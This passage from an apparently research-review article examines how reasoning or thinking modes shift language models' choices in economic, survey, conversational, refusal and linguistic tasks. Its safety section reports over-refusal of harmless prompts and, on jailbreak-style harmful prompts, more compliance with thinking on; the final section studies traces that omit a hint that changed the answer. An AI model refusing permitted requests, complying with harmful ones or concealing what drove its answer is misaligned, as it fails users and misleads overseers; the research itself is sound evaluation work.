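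On the disputed scenarios, thinking also increased agreement between the models, with the average number of agreeing pairs rising from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Some of this rise is expected because Madur selected scenarios on which the models disagreed when answering without thinking, and a second measurement would tend to find less disagreement even if thinking had no effect. Madur also notes that the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study.

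### Risk and position

A choice between investments allows a finer measurement than a yes-or-no verdict, because the experimenter can vary the options in small steps. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two portfolios, each described by its expected return μ and its standard deviation σ, which measures how widely returns vary. They told the models to "reply with A or B only", read the logits of the two labels, and presented each pair in both orders. Their main estimates used up to 680 pairs per open model. To these data they fitted the equation

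log-odds of A over B = α + κ(Δμ − βΔR), where R = σ² + μ² and Δ means A minus B

The parameter β measures risk aversion, and when β = 0, a portfolio's value to the model depends only on its expected return. κ measures how strongly a difference in value affects the choice, and α measures the bias towards whichever portfolio comes first.

For four small models, Buchanan and Foster also ran a version in which the model had to explain its reasoning before choosing. In the table below, the position figures express α as how often the model would choose the first portfolio if both were equally good. The β values are multiplied by 1,000. The middle column comes from two other prompts that ask for a direct answer in different words.

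| Model | First portfolio chosen, direct → reasoning | β, direct | β, direct with two other wordings | β, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% → 93% | 9.1 | 0.2 and 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59% → 82% | 11.4 | 4.3 and 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% → 89% | 7.9 | 6.5 and 5.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% → 24% | 3.1 | 3.3 and 3.6 | 3.9 |

Position bias grew in all four models when they reasoned first, and it changed direction in Qwen3-8B. κ also grew, so all the logit gaps may have become larger, but that does not fully explain the result, because the bias also grew in every model when measured in expected return (α divided by κ). In Llama, being listed first was worth about 4.5 percentage points of return without reasoning and 14.4 with it.

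The evidence that reasoning changes the direction of Qwen3-8B's bias is weaker. When Buchanan and Foster drew portfolio pairs at random, the model's α without reasoning was already about −1.0, close to the −1.1 they found with reasoning on the original pairs. The direction of its bias seems to depend on which pairs it is given.

Risk aversion fell in two models and rose in two. Under the equation, a model with β above 0.0057 would, for example, prefer a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation to a riskier one with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation. Llama's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050, so its preference would switch to the riskier portfolio. The other three models' preferences would not change.

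Rewording the direct prompt often had at least as large an effect as asking for reasoning. In Llama and Ministral, the two models whose risk aversion fell, at least one rewording without reasoning lowered β more than the reasoning prompt did. The comparison kept the model and portfolios fixed but changed the prompt, so the wording could have caused the falls. Buchanan and Foster also do not give the exact reasoning prompt or explain how they read the choice after the trace, so the readout may also have changed.

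### Reasoning and expected value

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a more consistent direction. They tested whether models' choices satisfy four axioms of rational choice:

- Completeness requires that the chooser can compare any two options.
- Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
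- Independence requires that a preference between two options survives when both are mixed with the same third option.

A chooser who satisfies all four axioms of expected utility theory behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Tak and colleagues gave the same questionnaires to models with and without thinking, and the thinking models satisfied the axioms more often across model families and sizes.

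Tak and colleagues also report that thinking models tend to maximise expected winnings when the prompt sets no other goal. For example, a model might choose between a guaranteed $5 and a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. In choices like this, Qwen3-4B with thinking on switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's average payout exceeded the sure amount. However, after the axiom tests, they limited most of their preference experiments to thinking models, so the lottery result is weak evidence of how thinking changed Qwen3-4B's choices.

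Even with thinking on, the models did not treat every decision as a calculation. Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a gamble with known 50–50 odds to one with unknown odds, even though the prompt gave no reason to expect worse odds. It set lower prices for selling an object than for buying it, the reverse of what people usually do. It also required less compensation for longer delays. The larger Qwen3-8B showed a more normal pattern for delays overall, but in one trace it calculated that $100 would grow to only $100.05 in a day at a realistic interest rate, then answered that it was indifferent between $100 today and $105 tomorrow.

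If reasoning moved models towards expected value, β should be closer to zero in Buchanan and Foster's data, but it rose in two of their four models, including Qwen3-8B. The two studies used different tasks and triggered reasoning differently, and the difference in tasks may matter most. In a lottery with stated odds, an obvious way to rank the options is to multiply each prize by its probability. But the portfolio prompt already states the expected returns, and no calculation determines how much return a given amount of risk is worth.

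### Survey answers

In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) kept the two prompts unusually similar. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 143 questions adapted from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. For example, they rated the importance of family in human life from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). The direct prompt was to "say a number from 1 to 4 and nothing else", while the chain-of-thought prompt was to give a step-by-step justification first and then the number.

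Libovický scaled all answers to run from 0 to 1, then averaged the squared differences between each model's average answers and those of American respondents. Lower numbers mean closer agreement. On this measure, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. Each model answered both with greedy decoding and with sampling at a temperature of 0.7.

| Model | Sampling, direct → reasoning | Greedy, direct → reasoning |
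|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.073 → 0.059 | 0.098 → 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 → 0.022 | 0.094 → 0.188 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.059 → 0.125 | 0.165 → 0.130 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.074 → 0.062 | 0.082 → 0.199 |

With sampling, the reasoning prompt brought three models closer to the American averages and moved EuroLLM further away. With greedy decoding, it brought Llama and EuroLLM closer and moved the other two further away. Only Llama moved in the same direction under both methods. Reasoning made Mistral's stated values much less like those of Americans with greedy decoding but more like them with sampling, so the choice of decoding method can reverse the apparent effect of reasoning.

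Each comparison changed one clause of the prompt and kept the model, questions and decoding method the same. However, each model answered the whole questionnaire in a single conversation, so its answers to later questions could depend on its earlier justifications as well as the current one.

Many answers can change without affecting accuracy or closeness to a human average. A model can match human averages on individual questions without matching the correlations between questions, so Libovický also measured whether answers that correlate in people correlate in models. After reasoning, Mistral's sampled answers were the closest of all to the American averages, but they matched the American correlations less well than its direct answers did. Qwen 2.5 matched the American correlations better after reasoning.

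### Looking for a common direction

Cooperation may have fallen because written reasoning makes a model calculate the payoffs and act on them. That would explain why GPT-4o kept its points after several steps of reasoning, since keeping them always earns more in a one-shot game. It would also fit Qwen3-4B's choices between lotteries. If so, reasoning should have large effects where a simple calculation contradicts the model's immediate answer, and irregular effects where no calculation applies, as with survey questions and most moral dilemmas.

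Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not fit this account well. With thinking on, it still contributed in 93% of public goods games, although the calculation is the same for every model. A model can evidently work through a social dilemma and decide to cooperate, so the effect of reasoning also depends on which considerations the model treats as reasons.

Li and Shirado's punishment games are a further problem for the payoff account, because punishing someone in a one-shot game only loses the punisher points. With thinking on, Claude punished less often when a partner had failed to share with it, as the account predicts. But it punished more often when one player had taken points from another, and it demanded higher offers before accepting a split of 100 points. DeepSeek-R1 differed from DeepSeek-V3 in the same three ways, while o1 punished less than GPT-4o in all three games.

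Reasoning might instead make choices more decisive without favouring any particular option. κ rose in all four of Buchanan and Foster's models, and Qwen3-4B switched sharply between the sure amount and the gamble. But reasoning made GPT-4o's decision in the public goods game harder to predict. Across repeated runs, its choices were nearly unanimous without reasoning and split about one to two after 15 steps.

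## Does reasoning first change when a model acts, refuses or reads words literally?

When the right choice depends on the situation, a model can make two kinds of error. An assistant in a group chat can interrupt for no good reason or stay silent when someone needs correcting. A chatbot can help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Reasoning first often reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, and a single accuracy score does not show this trade-off.

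### Speaking or staying silent

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) gave models part of a group conversation and had them decide whether to speak at that point. The conversations come from *When2Speak* (2026), a dataset of about 16,000 synthetic discussions that Mendi and Bent built with two colleagues. Speaking is the right choice at only about 13% of the decision points, for example when the group has accepted a false claim or needs a term defined.

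Qwen3-8B had to output one symbol to speak and another to stay silent. Its instructions were the same with thinking on and off, and only the final symbol counted. Without thinking, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent and missed 2.6% of the moments when it should have spoken. With thinking, the first rate fell to 23.2% and the second rose to 57.9%.

These percentages are consistent with a test set of 400 moments, 38 of which call for speaking. If so, Qwen3-8B spoke at 395 of them without thinking and at 100 with thinking. Its errors fell from 359 to 106, but a model that never spoke would have made only 38.

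The prompt asked GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 to reason, so its wording may have contributed to any change. GPT-4o almost never spoke in either condition. GPT-5.1 spoke more when it reasoned, whereas Qwen3-8B spoke less on the same task. GPT-5.1's rate of false interventions rose from 47.3% to 73.2%, which is too large a rise to be chance. Its rate of missed interventions fell from 31.2% to 18.8%. The missed rates for both GPT models are all multiples of one sixteenth, so they may rest on as few as 16 moments, and GPT-5.1's fall could come from two of them.

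### Threshold and discrimination

Suppose every moment in a conversation gives the model some amount of evidence that speaking would help. Moments when it should speak provide more evidence on average than moments when it should stay quiet, but the two groups overlap. The model speaks when the evidence passes a threshold. Raising the threshold prevents some false interventions but causes more missed ones. To reduce both errors at once, the model has to separate the two groups better, an ability called discrimination or sensitivity.

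Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas from signal detection theory. H is the share of cases in which the model acts when it should, FA is the share in which it acts when it shouldn't, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Discrimination (d′) measures how well a model tells the cases apart, and 0 means that it can't. A higher threshold (c) means that the model is more reluctant to act. Two models can have nearly the same accuracy but opposite thresholds. On a test of when to call a software tool, Dong and colleagues found that gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma rarely called the tool and Phi called it on most examples.

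The last two columns below come from applying the formulas to the *Why2Speak* error rates. The third row is for a version of Qwen3-8B that Mendi and Bent fine-tuned to output its decision immediately.

| Without → with reasoning | False interventions | Missed interventions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% → 23.2% | 2.6% → 57.9% | −0.4 → 0.5 | −2.1 → 0.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3% → 73.2% | 31.2% → 18.8% | 0.6 → 0.3 | −0.2 → −0.8 |
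| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 27.6% → 62.4% | 7.9% → 23.7% | 2.0 → 0.4 | −0.4 → −0.5 |

Thinking greatly raised Qwen3-8B's threshold for speaking, but it is less certain that it also improved discrimination. Without thinking, the model stayed silent only five times, so its d′ depends on very few decisions and has a standard error of about 0.5. With thinking, d′ is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2, so the model can tell the moments apart to some extent. It may also have been able to do so without thinking, but with a threshold so low that it spoke almost every time anyway.

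Even if a model favours speaking at every moment, it may give speaking a higher probability when it is needed. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen moment that calls for speaking scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't (0.5 is guessing). Mendi and Bent report an AUROC of 0.637 for Qwen3-8B with thinking but no figure without it. Forcing an answer at each decision point would give the probabilities needed to calculate that figure, which could settle the question.

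The fine-tuned model reached a d′ of 2.0 without reasoning, far above the original model's best with reasoning, so good discrimination on this task does not require a written trace. Turning reasoning on raised both kinds of error in the fine-tuned model, which a change of threshold alone cannot do. But fine-tuning had also damaged the model's ability to reason, so this result doesn't show how reasoning affects a model without that damage.

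Mendi and Bent also produced a nearly pure threshold shift, making a model too ready to speak without making it worse at telling when it should. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own successful traces and varied how often speaking was the right answer in the training examples. When speaking was right in half of them, the model's overall score fell well below the original's, but its AUROC stayed about the same, at 0.66.

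Thresholds also depend on the prompt and the sampling temperature. In *Represented but misread* (2026), stating how common one class of text was moved the log-odds of a post-trained Gemma 3 4B by 10.65 under one wording and 5.61 under another. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran three models through 168,000 trials and found that temperature changed both the threshold and discrimination. Different instructions or sampling settings can therefore shift the threshold even without reasoning. Mendi and Bent's comparison of Qwen3-8B with itself avoids the problem of wording, but a control that replaced the trace with filler suggests that much of the shift doesn't depend on what the trace says.

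### Refusing a request

A model can fail a safety test by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open reasoning models, with and without thinking, on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. They chose difficult prompts. Most of the harmful ones use tricks to get past a model's safety training, and many of the harmless ones look dangerous.

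Ri and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt in each condition. Four classifiers voted on whether each response was a refusal, and a prompt counted as refused if more than half of its responses were refusals. Labels based on 32 samples are much less noisy than labels based on three. A prompt that a model refuses 75% of the time would almost never get the wrong label, but one that it refuses 60% of the time would still get the wrong label about one time in six.

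Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same label when thinking was on, depending on the model and the type of prompt. In Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning, the labels that changed tended to move towards compliance, so these models became more helpful on harmless prompts and less safe on harmful ones. GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. No model improved on both types of prompt, so thinking seems mainly to shift the threshold for refusing, in a direction that depends on the model.

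Majority labels can hide real changes, just as top-option scoring can, so Ri and colleagues repeated the analysis using refusal rates and counted any movement in the right direction as an improvement. The pattern held, with a mild exception in Phi-4-Reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning have no built-in way to turn reasoning off. They do not normally answer without a reasoning trace, so their behaviour in that condition may partly result from the unusual input.

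The amount of reasoning affected compliance in much the same way as its presence did. When Ri and colleagues cut traces at a fraction of their natural length and made the models answer, the models generally complied more after longer traces, except for GPT-OSS-20B. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point changed little.

Much of the apparent deliberation also had no measurable effect on the outcome. Ri and colleagues had three other models label each sentence of a trace as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces changed sides at least once. For each change, they cut the trace before and after it and sampled 100 responses from each cut. In 71% to 92% of cases, the refusal rate did not differ significantly. (A classifier trained on the model's internal state at the first token of the trace could already predict the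 outcome fairly well.)

The opening words of a trace can strongly affect whether a model refuses. One existing safety method begins every trace with "Let's think about safety first." In Olmo-3-7B-Think, this cut compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6% to 30.7%, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones from 21.2% to 49.1%. Calculated from these rates, most of the change was in the threshold for refusing, which fell from 0.7 to −0.2. The model also became slightly better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, with discrimination rising from 0.3 to 0.5.

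### From "some" to "not all"

If someone says "Some boys play", most listeners conclude that not all of them do. The sentence would still be true if every boy played, but a speaker who knew that would normally have said "all". Linguists call this kind of inference an implicature. Similarly, "or" usually suggests "not both".

In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions such as whether someone who says that some teenagers criticize Guy believes that not all teenagers do. "Yes" is the "not all" reading and "No" is the literal one. The researchers were testing two theories of human conversation that predict opposite effects of thinking. If inferring "not all" takes effort, more thinking should produce more "Yes" answers. If listeners assume "not all" by default and drop it when they check what the words strictly mean, more thinking should produce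 fewer.

The experiment kept each model's weights fixed and varied only how much the model thought. Qwen3 models answered with thinking off, with thinking stopped after a set number of tokens, and with thinking allowed to continue until the model ended it. The question and sampling settings stayed the same, and the options appeared in random order on every trial.

Kou and colleagues measured answers in two ways. Their main measure is the percentage of parsed answers that take the "not all" reading. For the second, they forced an answer after the reasoning trace and calculated the log-odds of the "not all" answer over the literal one.

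With full thinking, the "not all" reading became 28.2 percentage points less common in Qwen3-8B, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.7 to 41.0. That test used only a few dozen items per word. On a larger set of 300, the fall was 37.7 points for "some" and the same for "or". Shorter thinking gave a very different result:

| Thinking allowed, Qwen3-8B | Change in "not all" readings | Change in "not both" readings |
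|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | +37.2 points | +4.0 points |
| 512 tokens | +5.1 points | −15.2 points |
| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 points | −31.3 points |
| No limit below 8,192 tokens | −28.2 points | −36.4 points |

The measured effect of reasoning on Qwen3-8B depends on the length of the trace. Compared with thinking off, 128 tokens of thinking seems to make the model much more likely to infer "not all", 512 tokens seems to make little difference, and full thinking seems to make the model literal. A single comparison between thinking on and off doesn't show how the model's answers change at intermediate lengths, so a small effect could mean that reasoning did nothing or that two large changes cancelled out.

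The 37-point rise is probably too large, because Kou and colleagues closed the short traces with Qwen3's own stopping phrase, which begins "Considering the limited time by the user". Suggesting that time is short may change how the model answers. At 1,024 tokens, leaving out the phrase made little difference (−24.4 points, against −21.8 with it), but the phrase could matter more after only 128 tokens of reasoning.

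A prefix probe cuts a finished trace at a chosen point, closes it and takes an answer there, without using the phrase. Kou and colleagues ran this probe on 300 "some" items with three traces each. Qwen3-8B took the "not all" reading 35.8% of the time with an empty trace, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% at the end. The early rise is therefore real, but closer to 16 percentage points than 37. The empty-trace result was close to the 38.8% found with thinking switched off, which suggests that cutting and closing a trace does not distort the answers much.

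In 67.4% of individual traces, the answer was "not all" at one of the early cuts and literal at the end. This pattern gives *Entertain, then Cancel* its title, but the counting rule was lenient because a single "not all" answer at any of up to eight cuts was enough. Words such as "technically", which Kou and colleagues had expected just before the change, appeared there in only 20.6% of the traces that changed and were more common in traces that never changed.

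Not every model showed the early rise. In Qwen3-32B, the "not all" reading had fallen by 17.2 points after 128 tokens and by 56.7 points at the end. In Qwen3.5-9B, it appeared to rise and then fall, but that curve covers only about a third of the traces, because the rest gave an unusable answer at at least one cut.

Averaging over items can also hide a reversal. On the larger set, thinking lowered Qwen3.8-27B's "not all" readings by 13.7 points overall. It lowered them by 59.7 points when both sentences in the question contained a negation, but raised them by 56.2 points when only the first did.

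### Models that moved the other way

Kou and colleagues tested 40 open reasoning models with and without thinking. With thinking, 30 read "some" or "or" more literally, four moved towards reading "some" as "not all" or "or" as "not both", one became more literal only when the question called for yes or no, and five showed no significant change. GPT-5 read the words more literally at high effort than at minimal effort. Two versions of DeepSeek-V4, tested separately, took the "not all" reading more often with thinking.

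Since "Yes" was always the "not all" answer, a growing tendency to say yes would look like a change in interpretation. Kou and colleagues checked for this by rewording the question so that "No" became the "not all" answer. Magistral-Small, one of the four exceptions, then moved 52.9 points towards the literal reading, so thinking had mainly made it say yes more often. Granite-3.3, another exception, moved slightly towards "not all" under both wordings. Dong and colleagues found a related problem with decisions about whether to act, where several models seemed reluctant to act mainly because they preferred the word "No".

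They also tried a question with three options, which asked whether the second sentence must be true, may be true or must be false if the first is true. Granite-3.3 became more literal on this version. So did Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose direction had been the opposite on the yes-or-no question. Its figures also include modal verbs (words such as "can"), which Kou and colleagues tested alongside "some" and "or":

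| Claude Sonnet 4.6, "some", "or" and modal verbs combined | Change with thinking |
|---|---|
| Non-literal readings, original yes-or-no question | +19.2 points |
| The same readings, reworded so that "No" gives them | −13.0 points |
| The same readings, three options | −9.7 points |
| "Yes" answers when the speaker's sentence is missing | +7.9 points |

Much of the explanation is in the last row, where thinking made Claude more likely to say yes even though there was no sentence to interpret. A researcher who asked only the original question would have reported that thinking makes Claude infer more from what people say, but the other two versions suggest the opposite.

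The same check complicates the result for Qwen3-8B. Thinking lowered its "not all" readings on the original question but raised them by 22.7 points, from almost zero, on the reworded one. A growing preference for "No" would produce both changes. Kou and colleagues point out that the "not all" reading also fell by 34.0 points with three options, where neither yes nor no favours a reading. But that version asks what follows logically from a sentence, so the literal answer is the correct one. The evidence for a real change in interpretation is stronger for Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b, which became more literal under both yes-or-no wordings. Even so, Qwen3-8B's answers after full thinking were mostly literal under both wordings.

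### Literal readings and better listening

Thinking made Qwen3-8B better at understanding other kinds of implied meaning. Its accuracy rose by 10.7 points on figurative language and by 17.5 points on a set of indirect answers to yes-or-no questions, such as "I've been so bored at work" in reply to "Do you want a new challenge?" These inferences require working out what the context implies, whereas the word "some" suggests "not all" almost automatically.

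The distinction between threshold and discrimination also applies to "some", since a good listener should infer "not all" only when the context supports it. Kou and colleagues reran ImplicatureX, an existing benchmark that includes contexts that support the inference and contexts that cancel it. Without thinking, Qwen3-8B recognised every implicature of this type but only 46.4% of the cancellations. With 512 tokens of thinking, the figures were 89.9% and 85.5%, a large gain in discrimination. With full thinking, they were 65.2% and 94.2%. The additional reasoning lowered recognition of implicatures by about 25 points and raised recognition of cancellations by only about 9, so it mostly made the threshold stricter. The benchmark is small, but the results suggest that an intermediate amount of thinking works best for this task.

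"Some of the boxes are empty" implies "not all" if the speaker has checked every box, but not if they have opened only a few. Most models barely made this distinction. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, which at low reasoning effort read "some" as "not all" 84.0 points more often when the speaker was fully informed. At high effort, the gap shrank to 62.5 points.

Training changes the immediate answer as well as the effect of reasoning. Without reasoning, the base version of OLMo-3 took the "not all" reading 75.6% of the time. That rate was 39.7% after training on worked reasoning traces and 32.1% in the finished thinking model. Thinking lowered the rate by 32.1 points before the last stage of training, but by only 2.6 points after it. The finished model was already fairly literal without reasoning, so testing the effect of thinking on that model alone would miss most of the change. Comparing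 OLMo-3's base and thinking versions would instead mix the effects of training and thinking, as comparing GPT-4o with o1 does.

As in the safety experiments, one sentence at the start of the trace could change the result. With normal thinking, Qwen3.5-9B took the "not all" reading 1.3% of the time. When its trace opened with a sentence about what the speaker intended to convey, it did so 44.9% of the time, slightly more than without thinking. Sentences of the same length about careful reasoning and strict logic raised the rate only to 11.5% and 5.1%, respectively. In Qwen3-8B, the sentence about intention raised the rate from zero to 12.8%, and the one about logic raised it to 9.0%. With so few items, these two effects are hard to tell apart.

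Asking for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt had a weaker effect than switching thinking on. Qwen3-32B took the "not all" reading 65.4% of the time without reasoning, 46.2% with a reasoning instruction and thinking off, and 15.4% in thinking mode. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 29.5%, 10.3% and zero. Each model's weights were the same in all three conditions, so estimates of reasoning's effect can differ greatly depending on whether an experiment uses an instruction or the built-in setting.

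## What else changes when a prompt asks for reasoning?

A reasoning instruction and a thinking mode can shift the same model's answers by very different amounts. One likely cause is that the instruction also changes the prompt's wording, which can affect the answer whether or not the model reasons. The new wording is a confound, meaning that it accompanies the change under study and could produce the result by itself. Suppose a model picks A after "reply with A or B only" and B after "think it through, then write your answer on a new line". The reasoning could have caused the switch, but so could the new format or the missing word "only".

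### What real prompt pairs change

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences stay consistent as an option improves. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same alternative. In GPT-5.4 Nano, the share of seven-step curves with no such dip rose from 25.3% with reasoning off to 58.2% with reasoning on. The full-sized GPT-5.4 reached 41.3% with reasoning off, less than Nano with reasoning on, and they suggest that reasoning matters more for coherence than a model's size.

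He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, compared direct and chain-of-thought prompts on tests with correct answers. Their two templates differ in more than the instructions about explicit reasoning, although they describe those instructions as the only difference. The table shows how the direct and reasoning prompts differed in each study.

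| Component | Preferences between outcomes | Gemma models on reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Role | None in either prompt | None → "logical reasoning assistant" |
| Request | Respond with only "A" or "B" → "Take your time to reason through the question" | Answer directly, without explanations → break the question into logical steps |
| List of steps | None in either prompt | None → analyze, deduce, finalize |
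| Answer format | A single letter → "Answer: A" or "Answer: B" | Unspecified → a sentence beginning "Therefore, the answer is" |
| Thinking setting | Off → on, where the model has one | Not used |

The Qwen3 templates from He and colleagues differ even more. The direct version forbids reasoning in several ways, limits the model to one sentence and includes a flag that turns thinking off. The reasoning version includes the role, the three steps, the answer format and a flag that turns thinking on.

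For the GPT-5.4 models, Ajayi and colleagues changed the wording and raised the reasoning setting from "none" to "high" at the same time, so their results don't isolate the effect of either change. The same kind of change had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.6 (76.0% to 80.1%) and lowered the score of GLM-4.5, an open model, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The coherence score makes the confound more serious because a completely flat curve has no dips and so counts as perfectly coherent. A model that always picks the option labelled A would produce a flat curve at 50% once the two orders are pooled. With reasoning on, the share of curves with a statistically clear upward trend fell in all six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both ways, even though the share without dips rose in five of them. More flat curves would produce both results. Since Buchanan and Foster found stronger position bias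 under a reasoning prompt in all four of their models, part of the gain in coherence may come from answers that depend less on the content of the options.

Some experiments make the direct condition unusual instead. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between lotteries, ended the prompt with "Please DO NOT REASON and DIRECTLY output your choice", and limited the output to eight tokens. They wanted to stop models from calculating expected values and to get quick, intuitive answers like those economists ask of people in similar experiments.

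In one series of the study's lotteries, option K gives a 30% chance of $40 and a 70% chance of $10, for an average of $19. Option U gives a 90% chance of $5 and a 10% chance of a top prize, which rises from $68 to $1,700 over 14 questions. A model that maximised expected winnings would switch to U when the top prize reached $150. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, the two closed models in the study, received chain-of-thought prompts but were not allowed to calculate expected winnings. Their traces therefore omit the calculation that would normally decide the choice. Comparing these two models with the five open ones also would not isolate the effect of having a trace, because the models and the prompt wording differ too.

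### How a prompt can move a choice without any reasoning

Giving the model a role changes the text on which every later token depends. "You are a logical reasoning assistant" could make the more analytical-sounding answer more probable at the first token, such as the option that saves more lives in a moral dilemma. When Sorokovikova and colleagues gave a small Llama model different identities, its exam accuracy barely changed. But exam questions have correct answers, which limit a role's effect, so roles could matter more in a choice between two acceptable outcomes.

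Advice in a prompt can favour one option more directly. "Be careful" may favour the safer investment, and "consider the consequences" may favour the option whose consequences the prompt describes in more detail. These words can affect the answer even if the model writes no reasoning, because they are part of its input. Li and Shirado's reflection prompt has this problem.

A new answer format changes the token just before the letter. A model may favour A more or less after "Answer:" than at the start of its turn. An example of the format can distort the answers more, as the sample answer "C" did with a Llama 2 model's first tokens. The phrase "Answer: A" in Ajayi and colleagues' reasoning prompt could have a similar effect, although the prompt also shows "Answer: B".

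Removing "only" lets the model write something before the letter, such as "Both options have merits", which can shift the choice that follows. It also lets the model refuse. Suppose a model picks A on 60 of 100 questions and B on 40 when it has to give a letter. When it doesn't have to, it declines to answer 20 of the questions on which it would have picked A. If the experimenter drops refusals, A's share falls from 60% to 50%, even though the model never switched from A to B. Ajayi and colleagues excluded replies they couldn't parse from their win rates, so a change in such replies could affect their results in this way.

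Sampling settings sometimes change along with the wording, and a lower temperature alone makes a model choose its preferred option more often.

Length limits can make reasoning look harmful. In He and colleagues' tests on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would score 25%, the reasoning prompt lowered accuracy from 41.9% to 19.7% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 32.8% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B. Their replies averaged 495 and 510 tokens, with little variation between questions, which suggests that most replies reached a limit of about 512 tokens before giving an answer. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,573 tokens on the same questions, and its accuracy rose from 34.3% to 42.9%. The limit probably caused the first two models' losses, so those losses are not good evidence that reasoning hurts accuracy on hard science questions.

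### Splitting the difference into three effects

A simple notation keeps these possibilities apart. Let Y(w, t, r) be the share of questions on which the recorded choice is A, given the wording w, the trace t and the readout r. Each of the three can take two values:

- w is 0 for the direct wording and 1 for the reasoning wording.
- t is 0 when no trace precedes the answer and 1 when a trace does.
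- r is 0 for a forced answer and 1 for a parsed answer.

The usual comparison measures Y(1,1,1) − Y(0,0,0), in which all three have changed. Changing them one at a time gives three separate effects:

Wording effect = Y(1,0,0) − Y(0,0,0)

Trace effect = Y(1,1,0) − Y(1,0,0)

Readout effect = Y(1,1,1) − Y(1,1,0)

The three effects add up exactly to the total difference because Y(1,0,0) and Y(1,1,0) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This requires no statistical assumptions, but calculating the separate effects takes two extra measurements. To measure Y(1,0,0), the experimenter gives the model the reasoning prompt but forces an answer before the model writes anything. To measure Y(1,1,0), the experimenter lets the model finish its trace, then forces an answer instead of parsing one from the text.

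The three components can be changed in six different orders, which all give the same total effect but can give different separate effects. For example, forced and written answers almost always agree after a full trace, so the readout effect will usually be tiny if the readout is changed last. Without a trace, the answers can differ widely, as they did in Gemma-7b, so an experimenter who changed the readout first could attribute a large part of the total to it. Either order is valid, but anyone reporting the three effects has to state which order they used.

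The order above is also the easiest to run. Measuring a parsed answer with the reasoning wording but no trace is awkward, because a model told to reason and free to write will normally produce a trace.

Setting t = 1 does not specify which trace is used. In Y(1,1,0), the model wrote the trace under the reasoning prompt. For Y(0,1,0), an experimenter could paste that same trace after the direct prompt or somehow get the model to write a new one there. Pasting the trace holds the text fixed, while generating a new one also lets the direct prompt's wording affect what the model writes.

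He and colleagues found a way to make models reason without a prompt that asks for it. They identified features inside each model that were more active under the reasoning prompt than under the direct one, then increased the activity of a few of them while the model produced its first token. The models often began to reason even though the prompt still demanded an answer without explanations. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, this raised Gemma-3-4B's score from 8.4% to 74.0%, close to the 78.1% it reached with the reasoning prompt. Most of the gain on these problems therefore doesn't require the reasoning prompt's wording. However, the intervention may do more than start the written reasoning, so the 66-point gain may not come from that reasoning alone.

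The same model, Gemma-3-4B, gave a different result on logic puzzles about the order of three objects. It scored 59.6% with the direct prompt, 65.6% when the intervention made it reason under that prompt, and 50.0% with the reasoning prompt. The model wrote 150 to 200 tokens on average in both reasoning conditions, yet the scores were almost 16 points apart. Comparing only the two prompts would suggest that reasoning harms the model on these puzzles, even though reasoning under the direct prompt raised its score. Combining the reasoning prompt with the intervention gave 80.8%, so that prompt doesn't rule out good performance. The prompt's wording and the quality of the reasoning traces it produces both seem to matter.

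### Direct and indirect effects

Wording can influence an answer directly, or it can change the trace, which then changes the answer. Statisticians use mediation analysis to separate these two paths, and they call the intermediate variable, here the trace, the mediator. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied the method to hints. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. The hinted option could be right or wrong, but it was always one the model had not picked before. They then studied cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer but its trace didn't mention the hint.

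For each question, they had one trace written without the hint and one written with it. They could combine either trace with either version of the question and read the probability p of the hinted answer:

Direct effect = average of p(hinted question, original trace) − p(original question, original trace)

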